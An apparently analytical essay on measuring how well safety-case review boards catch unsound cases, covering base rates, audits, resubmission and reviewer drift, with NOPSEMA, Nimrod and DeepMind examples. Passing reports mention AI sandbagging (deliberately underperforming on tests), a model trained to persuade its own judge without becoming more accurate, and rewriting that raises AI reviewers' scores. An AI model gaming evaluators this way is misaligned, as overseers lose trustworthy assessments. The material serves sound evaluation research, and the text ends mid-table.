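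With safety cases, the experts would also have to decide how serious each objection is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes external reviewers' objections, including inadequately defined terms and missing justifications for steps in the argument. Some gaps of this kind could be fatal to a case, while others only make it harder to follow. A rejection is justified if at least one objection is fatal, even if the rest are wrong.

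Judging objections also gives the share of rejections that are wrong, while the tester needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that are rejected. Suppose the board rejects 45 of 100 ordinary submissions, and experts find that five of those rejections were unjustified. Then 11% of the rejections are wrong, but the false alarm rate depends on how many of the 100 submissions are sound. If all 55 accepted cases are sound, there are 60 sound submissions and the rate is 8%. If ten of the accepted cases are unsound, there are 50 and the rate is 10%. The experts can't tell which rate is right by looking only at rejections.

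The share of objections that are wrong can rise while the number of wrong objections falls. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 longer instructions for reviewing machine-learning papers, its clearly false flags on clean papers fell from 12 to 9. Its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

For most boards, the best choice is probably a set of ordinary cases that have passed a deep audit, with matched flawed versions of some of them. Small arguments are useful as a low-effort first check, because a board that rejects many of them is unlikely to do better on long ones. Whichever source the tester uses, experts should examine the board's reasons for every rejection.

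### The board's result on 40 cases

In the running illustration, suppose independent auditors have examined 40 cases in depth and judged them sound. The tester mixes these cases with flawed ones, and the board accepts 36 of the 40. The board's estimated specificity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 97%.

If the board catches 80% of natural flaws and half of submissions are unsound, the residual risk is 18%, and it varies only from 17% to 21% across that interval for the false alarm rate. The uncertainty in the catch rate gives a much wider range, from 11% to 26%. So if a board accepts most sound cases, a tester with a limited budget would learn more about the residual risk by adding unsound cases to the test than by adding sound ones.

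Suppose four of the 40 cases were unsound and the auditors missed the flaws. The board's specificity then depends on how many of those four it accepted.

| Unsound cases the board rejected | Sound cases it accepted | Specificity | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 4 | 32 of 36 | 89% | 18.4% |
| 2 of the 4 | 34 of 36 | 94% | 17.5% |
| All 4 | 36 of 36 | 100% | 16.7% |

The residual risk hardly changes, but the value of a rejection changes a lot. If the board rejected all four, all its apparent false alarms were catches, and it did better than the auditors. If it accepted all four, its false alarm rate is 11%. At a base rate of 10%, about 56% of its rejections would then be wrong, and managers would have some reason to question them.

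Flaws that survive a deep audit are probably hard to find, so the board may well have accepted most of the four. Dong's packages show that a reviewer can also notice things that the person who prepared the items missed.

Re-examining only the four cases that the board rejected would bias the estimated specificity upward. The estimate would rise if any of those cases turned out to be unsound, and nothing the auditors found could lower it, because they would never discover an unsound case that both they and the board had accepted. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by rechecking all 90 of their labels, including those the reviewers agreed with. They changed 11, reclassifying eight "wrong" patches as correct and three "correct" patches as wrong.

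The tester should therefore have all 40 cases re-examined by people who don't know what the board decided and who follow rules written beforehand. If that is too much work, they can re-examine the four rejected cases and a random sample of the 36 accepted ones. In a sample of 12, for example, each case represents three of the 36, so if one proves unsound, the best estimate is that about three of the 36 are.

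## Estimating how often submitted and accepted cases are unsound

Most of the residual risks calculated so far assume that half of all submissions are unsound. That base rate is invented, and a planted-flaw test can't supply a real one, because the tester decides how many of the cases are flawed. In the illustrative board's tests, for example, the tester chose to include 120 unsound cases among the 160.

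Evidence about the base rate has to come from ordinary submissions. An organisation can estimate the rate from the share of submissions its board rejects, or audit some of them in depth.

### Working back from the rejection rate

The board rejects some unsound cases correctly and some sound cases by mistake. With b for the base rate, s for the catch rate on natural flaws and c for the specificity, the correct rejections make up bs of all submissions and the mistaken ones (1 − b)(1 − c). So

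rejection rate = bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)

Solving for b gives

b = (rejection rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In words, this is the rejection rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the board rejects 40% of its ordinary submissions and its specificity is 90%. The table shows what this implies per 1,000 submissions for catch rates of 95%, 80% and 66%. The board caught 95% of the planted flaws and 80% of the natural flaws in past cases. Its catch rate would be 66% if a fifth of natural flaws were of kinds that nobody planted and the board rarely caught those.

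| Catch rate | Unsound, rejected | Sound, rejected | Unsound, accepted | Sound, accepted | Base rate | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 335 | 65 | 18 | 582 | 35% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 343 | 57 | 86 | 514 | 43% | 14% |
| 66% | 354 | 46 | 182 | 418 | 54% | 30% |

The board rejects 400 cases and accepts 600 in every row, so nobody could tell from its record of decisions which row is true. But the share of accepted cases that are unsound ranges from one in 34 in the top row to almost one in three in the bottom row. A lower catch rate raises the residual risk in two ways. The board misses a larger share of the unsound cases, and the same number of rejections implies that more of the submitted cases were unsound.

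Errors in the specificity and the rejection rate also affect the estimates. If the catch rate is 80%, the 95% interval for the board's specificity (76% to 97%) gives a base rate between 29% and 48% and a residual risk between 10% and 16%. If the 40% rejection rate comes from only 100 submissions, the true rate could be from about 30% to 50%. That uncertainty alone would put the residual risk between about 8% and 23%.

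If a board has a false alarm rate of 10% but rejects only 6% of its submissions, the formula gives a negative base rate, which is impossible. With few submissions, this can happen by chance. Otherwise, at least one of the measured rates does not apply to ordinary work, perhaps because members are stricter when they suspect a test. For a reviewer who rejects sound and unsound cases equally often, like the die in the earlier example, the formula divides by zero because the rejection rate does not depend on the base rate.

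Resubmissions complicate the count. Suppose a developer resubmits an unsound case after each rejection, tidying up the presentation but leaving the flaw in place. If the board has an independent 80% chance of catching the flaw each time, there is a 49% chance that it will accept the case by the third attempt. An organisation should therefore record each system's submission history as well as the total number of decisions.

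Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), publishes figures on how often it rejects real safety cases. Its *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025* explains that operators can't begin offshore activities until they have satisfied NOPSEMA that they will manage the risks properly. In 2025, NOPSEMA finished assessing 14 new safety cases, of which it accepted 86%, and 99 revisions of existing ones, of which it accepted 82%. In total, it refused 20 of 113, or 18%. In the first nine months of 2024, it accepted 83% of 12 new cases and 89% of 45 revisions.

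The 18% refusal rate is compatible with very different base rates of unsound cases, because the tables include neither a catch rate nor a specificity. If the regulator wrongly refused 18% of sound cases, all 113 submissions could have been sound. If it never refused a sound case but caught only half of the unsound ones, 40 submissions were unsound, and 20 of those were among the 93 accepted. Both extremes are unlikely, but the acceptance figures alone can't rule out either.

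NOPSEMA counts cases accepted with conditions as "accepted", and its figures leave out cases recalled or cancelled before a decision, some of which may have been weak. During 2025 the share of safety cases refused fell from 26% in the first quarter to 6% in the last. Operators may have submitted better cases, or assessors may have become more lenient. With only 30 to 35 decisions in each of those quarters, some of the fall may also be chance.

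### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

A more direct method is to pick accepted cases at random and audit each one in depth. The share found to be unsound is an estimate of the residual risk, so the organisation doesn't need to know the catch rate, the specificity or the base rate.

Suppose auditors examine 20 of the cases that the illustrative board accepted and find no unsound ones. The 95% upper bound on the residual risk is then

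1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%

If more than 14% of accepted cases were unsound, the chance of 20 clean audits in a row would be below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean audits gives a quick approximation of that 14% threshold, which is 15% here.

An audit can also miss flaws. If it finds only 70% of unsound cases, then at a residual risk of 20% the auditors would find, on average, 14% of the cases they audit unsound, so the upper bound rises to about 20%. To measure that 70%, the organisation would need a second team to audit some of the same cases, or a set of cases with documented natural flaws to test the auditors on. It can't measure it by counting clean audits.

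Even so, 20 clean audits can help distinguish between some of the rows in the table above. If the residual risk were 30%, the chance of 20 clean audits would be less than one in 1,000 with perfect audits, and below 1% with audits that find 70% of unsound cases. The middle row, with a residual risk of 14%, is harder to rule out, because the chance is about 5% with perfect audits and 12% with the weaker ones.

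If one of the 20 cases proves unsound, the upper bound rises only from 14% to 22%, assuming perfect audits. A decision-maker who will tolerate a risk of at most 1% needs 299 clean audits in a row to bring the bound that low, just as showing a 99% catch rate takes 299 catches in a row.

Few organisations could carry out that many audits. The review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, took about four person-months. At that rate, 20 audits would take almost seven person-years, and 299 would take about a hundred. Many safety cases are simpler and would take less time to audit, but an organisation that wants a 1% bound will have to combine audits with other evidence.

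#### What one deep audit found

The DeepMind review illustrates what so much work can produce. Besides finding the problems with scope, hazards and theory described earlier, the reviewers examined how well the evidence supported the claims. DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that required stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and of how people oversee it). The reviewers thought the poor results gave moderate support to the claim that the model could not reliably do those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

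The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, but had not estimated the risks they left or explained why those risks were acceptable.

The reviewers also praised DeepMind for its clear argument and for its thoughtful tests, which it had released for others to use. They approved of its claim that the model was unable to cause severe harm, because this avoided the harder problem of proving that the model had the right goals. They found the case more open about its own possible weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

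The reviewers had limited access to DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no detailed model of the system or its surroundings, and no hazard analysis beyond what the company had published, so they spent time building their own. They wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

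It is hard to say how this review should count in an estimate of residual risk. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision and found important gaps, which suggests it was unsound for that purpose. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research. If nobody relied on the case for a decision, it doesn't belong in a sample of accepted cases. An organisation auditing its acceptances should draw the sample from its decision records, including cases it would prefer not to publish.

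The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards its own case. This approach helps find flaws, but it could produce false alarms. If auditors wrongly condemn 10% of sound cases, they will call two out of 20 sound cases unsound on average. An audit also has a catch rate and a specificity, so the correction for the rejection rate applies to it too. Other experts should therefore check the auditors' findings, as they would the board's rejections.

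#### Auditing rejected cases as well

If the audit includes some rejected cases and none are labelled, the auditors can't infer from a case's presence in the sample that the board accepted it. Including rejected cases also lets the organisation estimate the base rate of unsound submissions and check the board's catch rate for the flaws in current submissions.

Suppose the auditors of the illustrative board also examine 20 rejected cases, chosen at random, and find 17 unsound. Since the board rejects 40% of submissions, about 0.40 × 85% = 34% of all submissions are unsound and rejected. The audits of 20 accepted cases found none unsound, so the share of submissions that are unsound and accepted is between zero and 0.60 × 14% = 8%. The base rate is then between 34% and 42%, and the board catches between 80% and 100% of unsound cases. These ranges don't depend on planted flaws, but they assume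 perfect audits and ignore the sampling error in the 17, which is large.

### When auditors miss what the board missed

The adjustment for imperfect audits is easy to get wrong. The 70% has to be the share of unsound *accepted* cases that an audit would find. Flaws in those cases are harder to find than flaws in unsound cases in general, because the board has already reviewed those cases and missed the flaws.

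If a fifth of natural flaws fall outside the planted classes, the board that catches 80% of the flaws inside those classes and 10% of those outside accepts 34 of every 100 unsound submissions. Of these, 16 have flaws inside the planted classes and 18 have flaws outside. Suppose the auditors are more thorough than the board but have the same training, so they find 90% of the flaws inside the planted classes but still only 10% of those outside. They would find the flaws in 74 of the 100 unsound submissions if they audited them all, but in only about 16 (48%) of the 34 that the board accepted.

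The upper bound from 20 clean audits is then 29%. Testing the same auditors on a fair sample of unsound submissions would have given a bound of about 19%. If the auditors could find only the flaws that the board finds, every audit of an accepted case would come back clean, no matter how many of those cases were unsound.

Two careful reviewers of the same safety case can find mostly different faults. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers independently mark faulty reasoning in a European safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft. One marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking an inference that kept recurring. But each also marked two instances of ambiguous or misleading language, and none of those instances were the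 same.

The second reviewer found many things that the first had not marked, which is mildly encouraging about shared blind spots but discouraging about relying on a single auditor. The reviewers knew the classical fallacies but were not experts in air traffic, so both could have missed a technical flaw that a controller would have noticed.

Some audits don't examine the argument at all. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft (described below), complained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process and neglect the substance. He quoted a witness at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of that kind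 could approve 20 unsound cases in a row if each had the right signatures.

Auditors, like a second review team, should have different expertise from the board's and no access to its findings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers analyse the routes to harm and judge the remaining risk for themselves before they read the developer's assessment. People who operate or maintain the system should also take part. Haddon-Cave reported that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write its safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

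These precautions make a shared blind spot less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much. A decision-maker should treat any assumed audit catch rate as a guess and see how the bound changes if the true rate is half as high.

### Why the cases people study do not give a base rate

The best-known unsound safety case is probably the one for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how a safety case that missed the danger came to be approved.

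According to the review's executive summary, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

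The review is strong evidence that an acceptance can be worthless even when a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser all took part. It can't show how common such acceptances are, because investigators examined this case after the aircraft had exploded.

Accident investigations can greatly overstate how often accepted cases are unsound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted cases are unsound, and that 2% of the systems with unsound cases have a serious accident, compared with 0.1% of those with sound ones. On average, each group will have about one accident, so about half of the cases that investigators examine will be unsound, roughly ten times the true rate of 5%. Investigators could work back to the 5% only if they knew both accident rates. Hindsight adds to the overestimate, because an ambiguous step in the argument looks like an obvious flaw once everyone knows what failed.

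Choosing cases for other reasons can also distort the sample. Greenwell and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and selected three that non-experts could follow. They counted 29 fallacies in the case for reducing the distance between aircraft, 14 in arguments for all of European airspace and two in a case for a Swiss radioactive waste store.

Some of the fallacies were substantial. Neither of the arguments for the whole airspace covered interactions between regions, such as one controller handing an aircraft to the next. The case for reducing the distance between aircraft included the claim that there was enough direct evidence of the validity of the flight crew training design. Three of the four premises offered for this claim were only that someone had specified parts of the training.

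The study found flaws in all three arguments it examined, but that doesn't establish a base rate of 100%. Both of the European arguments were preliminary, and authors normally correct some flaws before a final version. One inference, used repeatedly in the same argument, accounted for 15 of the 29 fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues were studying the form of the arguments and did not say which fallacies, if any, left the main claim unsupported. Their results are good evidence that real safety cases can contain the faults that a tester would want to plant.

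Publication also limits which cases outsiders can review. They could review the DeepMind case because the company published it. A company may publish its most careful work and keep weaker cases private, or it may publish early research and keep its decision documents confidential. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't correct for the resulting bias.

Regulators' later actions have a similar problem. Between 2016 and 2025, NOPSEMA completed 884 assessments of new or revised safety cases. Over the same period it requested a revised safety case 11 times and gave notice three times of its intent to withdraw acceptance. The ratio of these 14 actions to the 884 assessments, 1.6%, is not an estimate of residual risk. Changes to a facility after its case was accepted may have prompted some of the actions, and a flaw that nobody noticed would not have prompted any. Some of the 14 may also concern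 cases accepted before 2016.

#### Too few frontier AI cases to sample

Developers of the most capable AI systems have written few safety cases so far. A company that has accepted six can audit all of them rather than a random sample. If the audits are perfect, it will know how many of the six are unsound, but much less about whether the seventh will be. If it treats the six as a random sample of the cases it might accept, and the audits find all six sound, the upper bound on the share of unsound cases is 39%.

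Even that bound may be too optimistic. If the six cases reuse the same template, or the same theory about how a model could cause harm, an error that the auditors overlook in one will probably be in the others too. The six audits may then provide little more evidence than one.

With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the decision-maker's prior opinion. Someone who starts by treating every residual risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely will, after six clean audits, put the chance that the seventh accepted case is unsound at one in eight. A colleague whose starting opinion was equivalent to having already seen three unsound cases and no sound ones would put it at four in eleven. Both should state their starting assumptions, because the audits can't settle the disagreement.

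Several companies could pool their audits to get a larger sample. Besides the DeepMind review, the research organisation METR has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, in October 2025 and March 2026, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* names these reviews as the closest related work. But the pooled result would be an average over companies whose authors and boards may differ greatly, so it would make a careful board's acceptances look worse than they are and a careless board's look better.

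## When authors, reviewers or conditions change after the test

Even a rate measured on a single board can become out of date for that board. The illustrative board caught 80% of natural flaws and accepted 90% of sound cases. Its members followed one set of instructions, judged the kinds of case that developers were writing at the time, and had no reason to favour either verdict. If the members or any of these conditions change, the rates may change too, while people go on quoting the old ones.

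### Resubmitting until a case passes

Suppose an unsound case has a 5% chance of passing, and its developer resubmits it unchanged after every rejection. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the board accepts it at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.95^n

This is 40% for 10 attempts and 64% for 20.

Most sound cases pass on the first attempt, so unsound ones make up a growing share of later attempts. The table shows how the illustrative board would handle 2,000 submissions, half of them unsound, if every rejected developer resubmitted the same case.

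| Attempt | Unsound, accepted | Sound, accepted | Share of acceptances that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Second | 160 | 90 | 64% |
| Third | 128 | 9 | 93% |

Across all three attempts, 33% of accepted cases are unsound. The true figures should be lower, because most real developers repair something before they resubmit. But an acceptance on the third attempt deserves much less trust than one on the first, unless the developer can show what changed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a program that passes on one of the harder remaining tasks is more likely to be wrong.

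The 40% can be too high because some flaws are much easier to miss than others. If the board always catches nine flaws in ten and misses the tenth half the time, its average miss rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of unsound cases will pass within ten attempts. Iyengar (2026) reports a similar gap in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a model solving maths problems. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time, which would give a 96% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

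Human verdicts are also partly repeatable. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with an average acceptance rate of 22.7%. The two figures would have been equal if the verdicts were independent, and the first would have been zero if the committees had always agreed. The comparison with safety cases is loose because a conference also rejects papers that have no serious flaw.

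The 40% can also be too low, because the developer learns something from each rejection. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after each rejection, it reaches 50% on the tenth attempt, and the chance of at least one acceptance across the ten attempts is 97%.

An organisation that keeps each system's submission history, including withdrawn attempts, can compare acceptances on first and later attempts to see whether resubmission affects the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends similar records for automatic checks on software, with a separate entry for each retry and the exact versions of the work and the checker listed with each verdict. Without such records, a team that retries until it gets a pass will accept work that passed by luck.

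A resubmission should also come with the board's earlier objections and the developer's answer to each, and a new panel should not be able to accept the case while any of those objections stands. NeurIPS had a somewhat similar rule. It accepted a duplicated paper if either committee did, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers for that reason.

### Authors who learn what reviewers object to

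A developer whose case the board has rejected can fix the flaw or remove whatever made the reviewer notice it. Suppose a reviewer objects that nobody has calibrated the drone's battery monitor. The developer could calibrate it, or could rewrite the passage so that the question no longer comes to mind. A developer who is sure the drone is safe may rewrite the passage in good faith, seeing the objection as a complaint about the writing.

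Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced this effect in small language models answering school maths questions. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it to write answers that it would approve. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead in a control run, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

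Zhou also tried a panel of three models from different developers that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. When the model was allowed to reason that way, about 84% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 points. Another reason the base rate matters is that an author who is usually right has few errors to make convincing.

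Evidence from reviews of research papers is weaker. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a language model review 984 papers and make cosmetic edits in response, over ten rounds. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore noise. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) both report larger effects, with rewriting a paper tending to raise AI reviewers' scores even when the research stays the same.

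Authors also learn from wrong rejections. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that had rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model then declined to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, although it got 94% of them right when it could not say "I don't know". Similarly, if a review board objects whenever a developer admits an unresolved doubt, developers may stop admitting doubts, leaving later reviewers with less information.

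The catch rate can fall even if nobody studies the reviewers, because better authors make subtler mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 older models that wrote programs for the same tasks. The share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests ranged from 1.5% for one of the weakest models to 31% for GPT-4o. A catch rate measured on cases that engineers wrote themselves may therefore not hold once the engineers start drafting with a capable AI system.

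A fall in the catch rate is easy to mistake for an improvement in the submissions. Suppose the board's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% as authors adapt, while half of all submissions remain unsound. The board now rejects 35% of submissions instead of 45%. An analyst who puts the 35% and the old catch rate into the formula from the previous section will conclude that the base rate has fallen from 50% to 36% and the residual risk from 18% to 11%. In fact the residual risk has risen to 31%. The warning sign is that the rejection rate falls while deep audits of accepted cases find at least as many flaws as before.

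Zhou's experiments also suggest a countermeasure. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was told to rework each problem while looking at the submitted answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, even though it could still see the submitted one. A safety case has no single number to compare, but board members, like the auditors in the previous section, can analyse the routes to harm before they read the developer's argument. The benefit would probably be smaller than in school maths, where a judge who works independently usually gets the right answer.

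### Reviewing when flaws are rare

In the illustrative board's tests, 120 of the 160 cases were unsound. If only one in ten ordinary submissions is unsound, members may read them less suspiciously than they read the test cases.

Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects detection mostly with pictures. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

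Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among breast-screening specialists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workflow, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a session they knew was part of a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the ordinary workflow.

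Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. The comparison is still close to the one a decision-maker needs, because a planted-flaw test also differs from ordinary work in several ways at once.

Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to tell it from a distractor. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target, but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. The smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean some weak results went unpublished.

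A shift of this kind raises both the miss rate and the specificity. Suppose the illustrative board can tell sound cases from unsound ones as well as before, but becomes more reluctant to reject cases, and its catch rate drops to 65%. Under the standard model of such decisions, its specificity rises from 90% to about 96%. At a base rate of 10%, the residual risk rises from 2.4% to 3.9%. The board also raises fewer than half as many false alarms, so managers may think its work has improved.

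It is uncertain how far any of this applies to reading arguments. Caruso and colleagues combined only studies of visual search, and there appears to be no equivalent experiment on safety cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some of the laboratory effect can come from a habit of pressing the "absent" button too fast, which does not resemble how a board reads a 500-page document. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention, which could easily happen to someone reading a long document.

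Feedback makes the prediction even harder. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In other experiments they describe, people sorted items into categories without feedback, and the effect reversed, so that people began to include doubtful examples as clear ones became rare. A review board seldom learns whether it was right, so it might respond to a run of good cases by treating trivial faults as serious.

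Reviewers may miss a rare class of flaw even when other flaws are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A board that often sees omitted hazards might stay alert to them and still overlook sabotage if it rarely sees any.

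A tester can reduce the problem by adding more sound cases to the test. To find out whether the problem exists, the tester has to compare the board's catch rate in the test with its catch rate on similar flaws planted in ordinary work.

### Leaked tests and updated reviewers

Testers will want to reuse their base cases, and reviewers may come to recognise them. If the board has seen 20 of 60 flawed cases before, it may reject all 20 and catch 80% of the other 40. It would then score 52 out of 60, or 87%.

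With language models the leak can be less obvious, because their training data may include a published test. Teo and colleagues point out that even if it doesn't, a system with internet access could look up the original version of an altered paper and compare the two. They also found AI reviewers vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

The clearest sign of a leak is a higher catch rate on old test cases than on new ones of similar difficulty. Testers should keep their cases private, block access to the originals and replace some cases every round. Yang and colleagues took a related approach by building their test set from recent unpublished research papers, using an automatic process that anyone can rerun on newer ones.

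The reviewer can also change, because a company may replace a hosted model or edit its instructions. Even small edits can have large effects. Dong nearly halved the false alarms on scientific code by rewording a task. Hatzel and colleagues found that no prompt was best for every model. GPT-5.4-mini's scores for accepted papers differed from the human average by 0.58 points on a five-point scale under the best of five prompts, and by 0.88 points on average across all five.

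An organisation should run a new test when:

- it changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the rule for combining verdicts;
- several board members leave, or managers cut the time for each review;
- developers adopt a new drafting tool or submit a new kind of system;
- a deep audit or an accident reveals a class of flaw that the last test left out;
- someone outside the testing team has seen the test cases;
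- the acceptance rate moves by more than chance would explain and nobody knows why.

When the reviewer is a language model, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same private cases and compare the results case by case, because the total can hide a change. Both versions might reject 48 of 60 flawed cases, even though the new one misses six that the old one caught and catches six others. If the flaw in all six newly missed cases is an omitted hazard, the update has made the model worse at finding that kind of flaw.

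### Planting cases in ordinary work

A human board can't take a full test every time something changes. Adding unannounced cases with planted flaws to its ordinary work takes less effort and can show when a new test is due. It also measures how the board performs under its usual deadlines, with flaws about as rare as they normally are.

Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

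A few planted cases are enough to detect a large decline in a board's catch rate, but not a small one. Suppose a tester plants 12 a year and investigates if the board catches six or fewer. A board that still catches 80% would trigger an investigation about one year in fifty. If its catch rate had fallen to 50%, the chance of an investigation in the first year would be 61%.

Someone outside the board must know which cases are planted and stop any acceptance from taking effect. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious patient details and kept the results out of the official records, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a test mammogram. Disguising a planted case is harder in a small industry, where a board would notice an unfamiliar developer, so the tester may have to ask real developers to submit altered versions of their own cases.

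Planted cases might also make reviewers more alert, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues found that adding trials with known targets helped people find rare letters on a screen, mainly when the added targets resembled the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group had tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

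The planted cases have to change as real submissions do. If they imitate submissions from three years ago, the board may keep catching them while missing the flaws in better-written current submissions. A company that reviews six safety cases a year also can't hide many planted cases among them. Adding six would make at least half of the cases the board reviews unsound, and flaws would no longer be rare.

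## Deciding whether the measurements support trust in an acceptance

Suppose the illustrative board has just accepted a safety case, and someone has to decide whether the system goes into use. The organisation has tested the board on planted flaws, natural flaws and sound cases, and has audited some of its past acceptances. The decision-maker can combine the results in five steps:

1. Set the highest residual risk worth tolerating, given the harm at stake.
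2. Check that the measurements apply to this kind of case and to the board as it is now.
3. Calculate the residual risk from the best estimates, then again from pessimistic ones.
4. Compare the answer with what deep audits of accepted cases have found.
5. Accept the case, narrow its claim, or ask for more evidence.

The limit should be in writing before anyone sees the results. Otherwise people will be tempted to call whatever risk they find tolerable.

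### Setting the tolerable risk

Let D be the cost of getting more evidence, including the cost of delay, and let L be the extra loss to expect from acting on an unsound case. If the residual risk is r, going ahead now costs rL on average and waiting costs D. Going ahead is therefore the better choice only if

r < D / L

Suppose a serious accident would cost $1 billion, and its probability is 2% if the safety case is unsound and 0.1% if the case is sound. Then L is 1.9% of $1 billion, or $19 million. If more evidence would cost $2 million, the tolerable risk is 2/19, or about 10%. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the tolerable risk is about 1%.

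This assumes that the extra evidence would expose any serious flaw and that the developer would then repair it. If that happens only half the time, waiting is worth half as much and the tolerable risk doubles. The accident probabilities are also hard to estimate. People whose estimates of L differ by a factor of ten can still work together if they check whether both limits lead to the same decision.

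If a system could cause a catastrophe, the limit may be too low for any feasible test of a review board to support. Even a 1% limit takes 299 clean audits in a row. A system like this needs protection that works even if its safety case is unsound, such as strong containment.

A decision-maker can't estimate L if the safety case doesn't say what harm it covers. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had to choose their own definition of severe harm, which included 100 to 1,000 deaths in a single incident. They then used a method from car safety based on a harm's severity, people's exposure to it and how well anyone could control it. They concluded that the case probably needed a high level of rigour, and recommended that reviewers make this assessment themselves and compare it with the developer's.

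### Combining the illustrative board's results

The board rejects 40% of its submissions and accepted 90% of the sound cases in its test. The table shows how the residual risk changes as the organisation learns more about the catch rate.

| Evidence about the catch rate | Catch rate | Residual risk |
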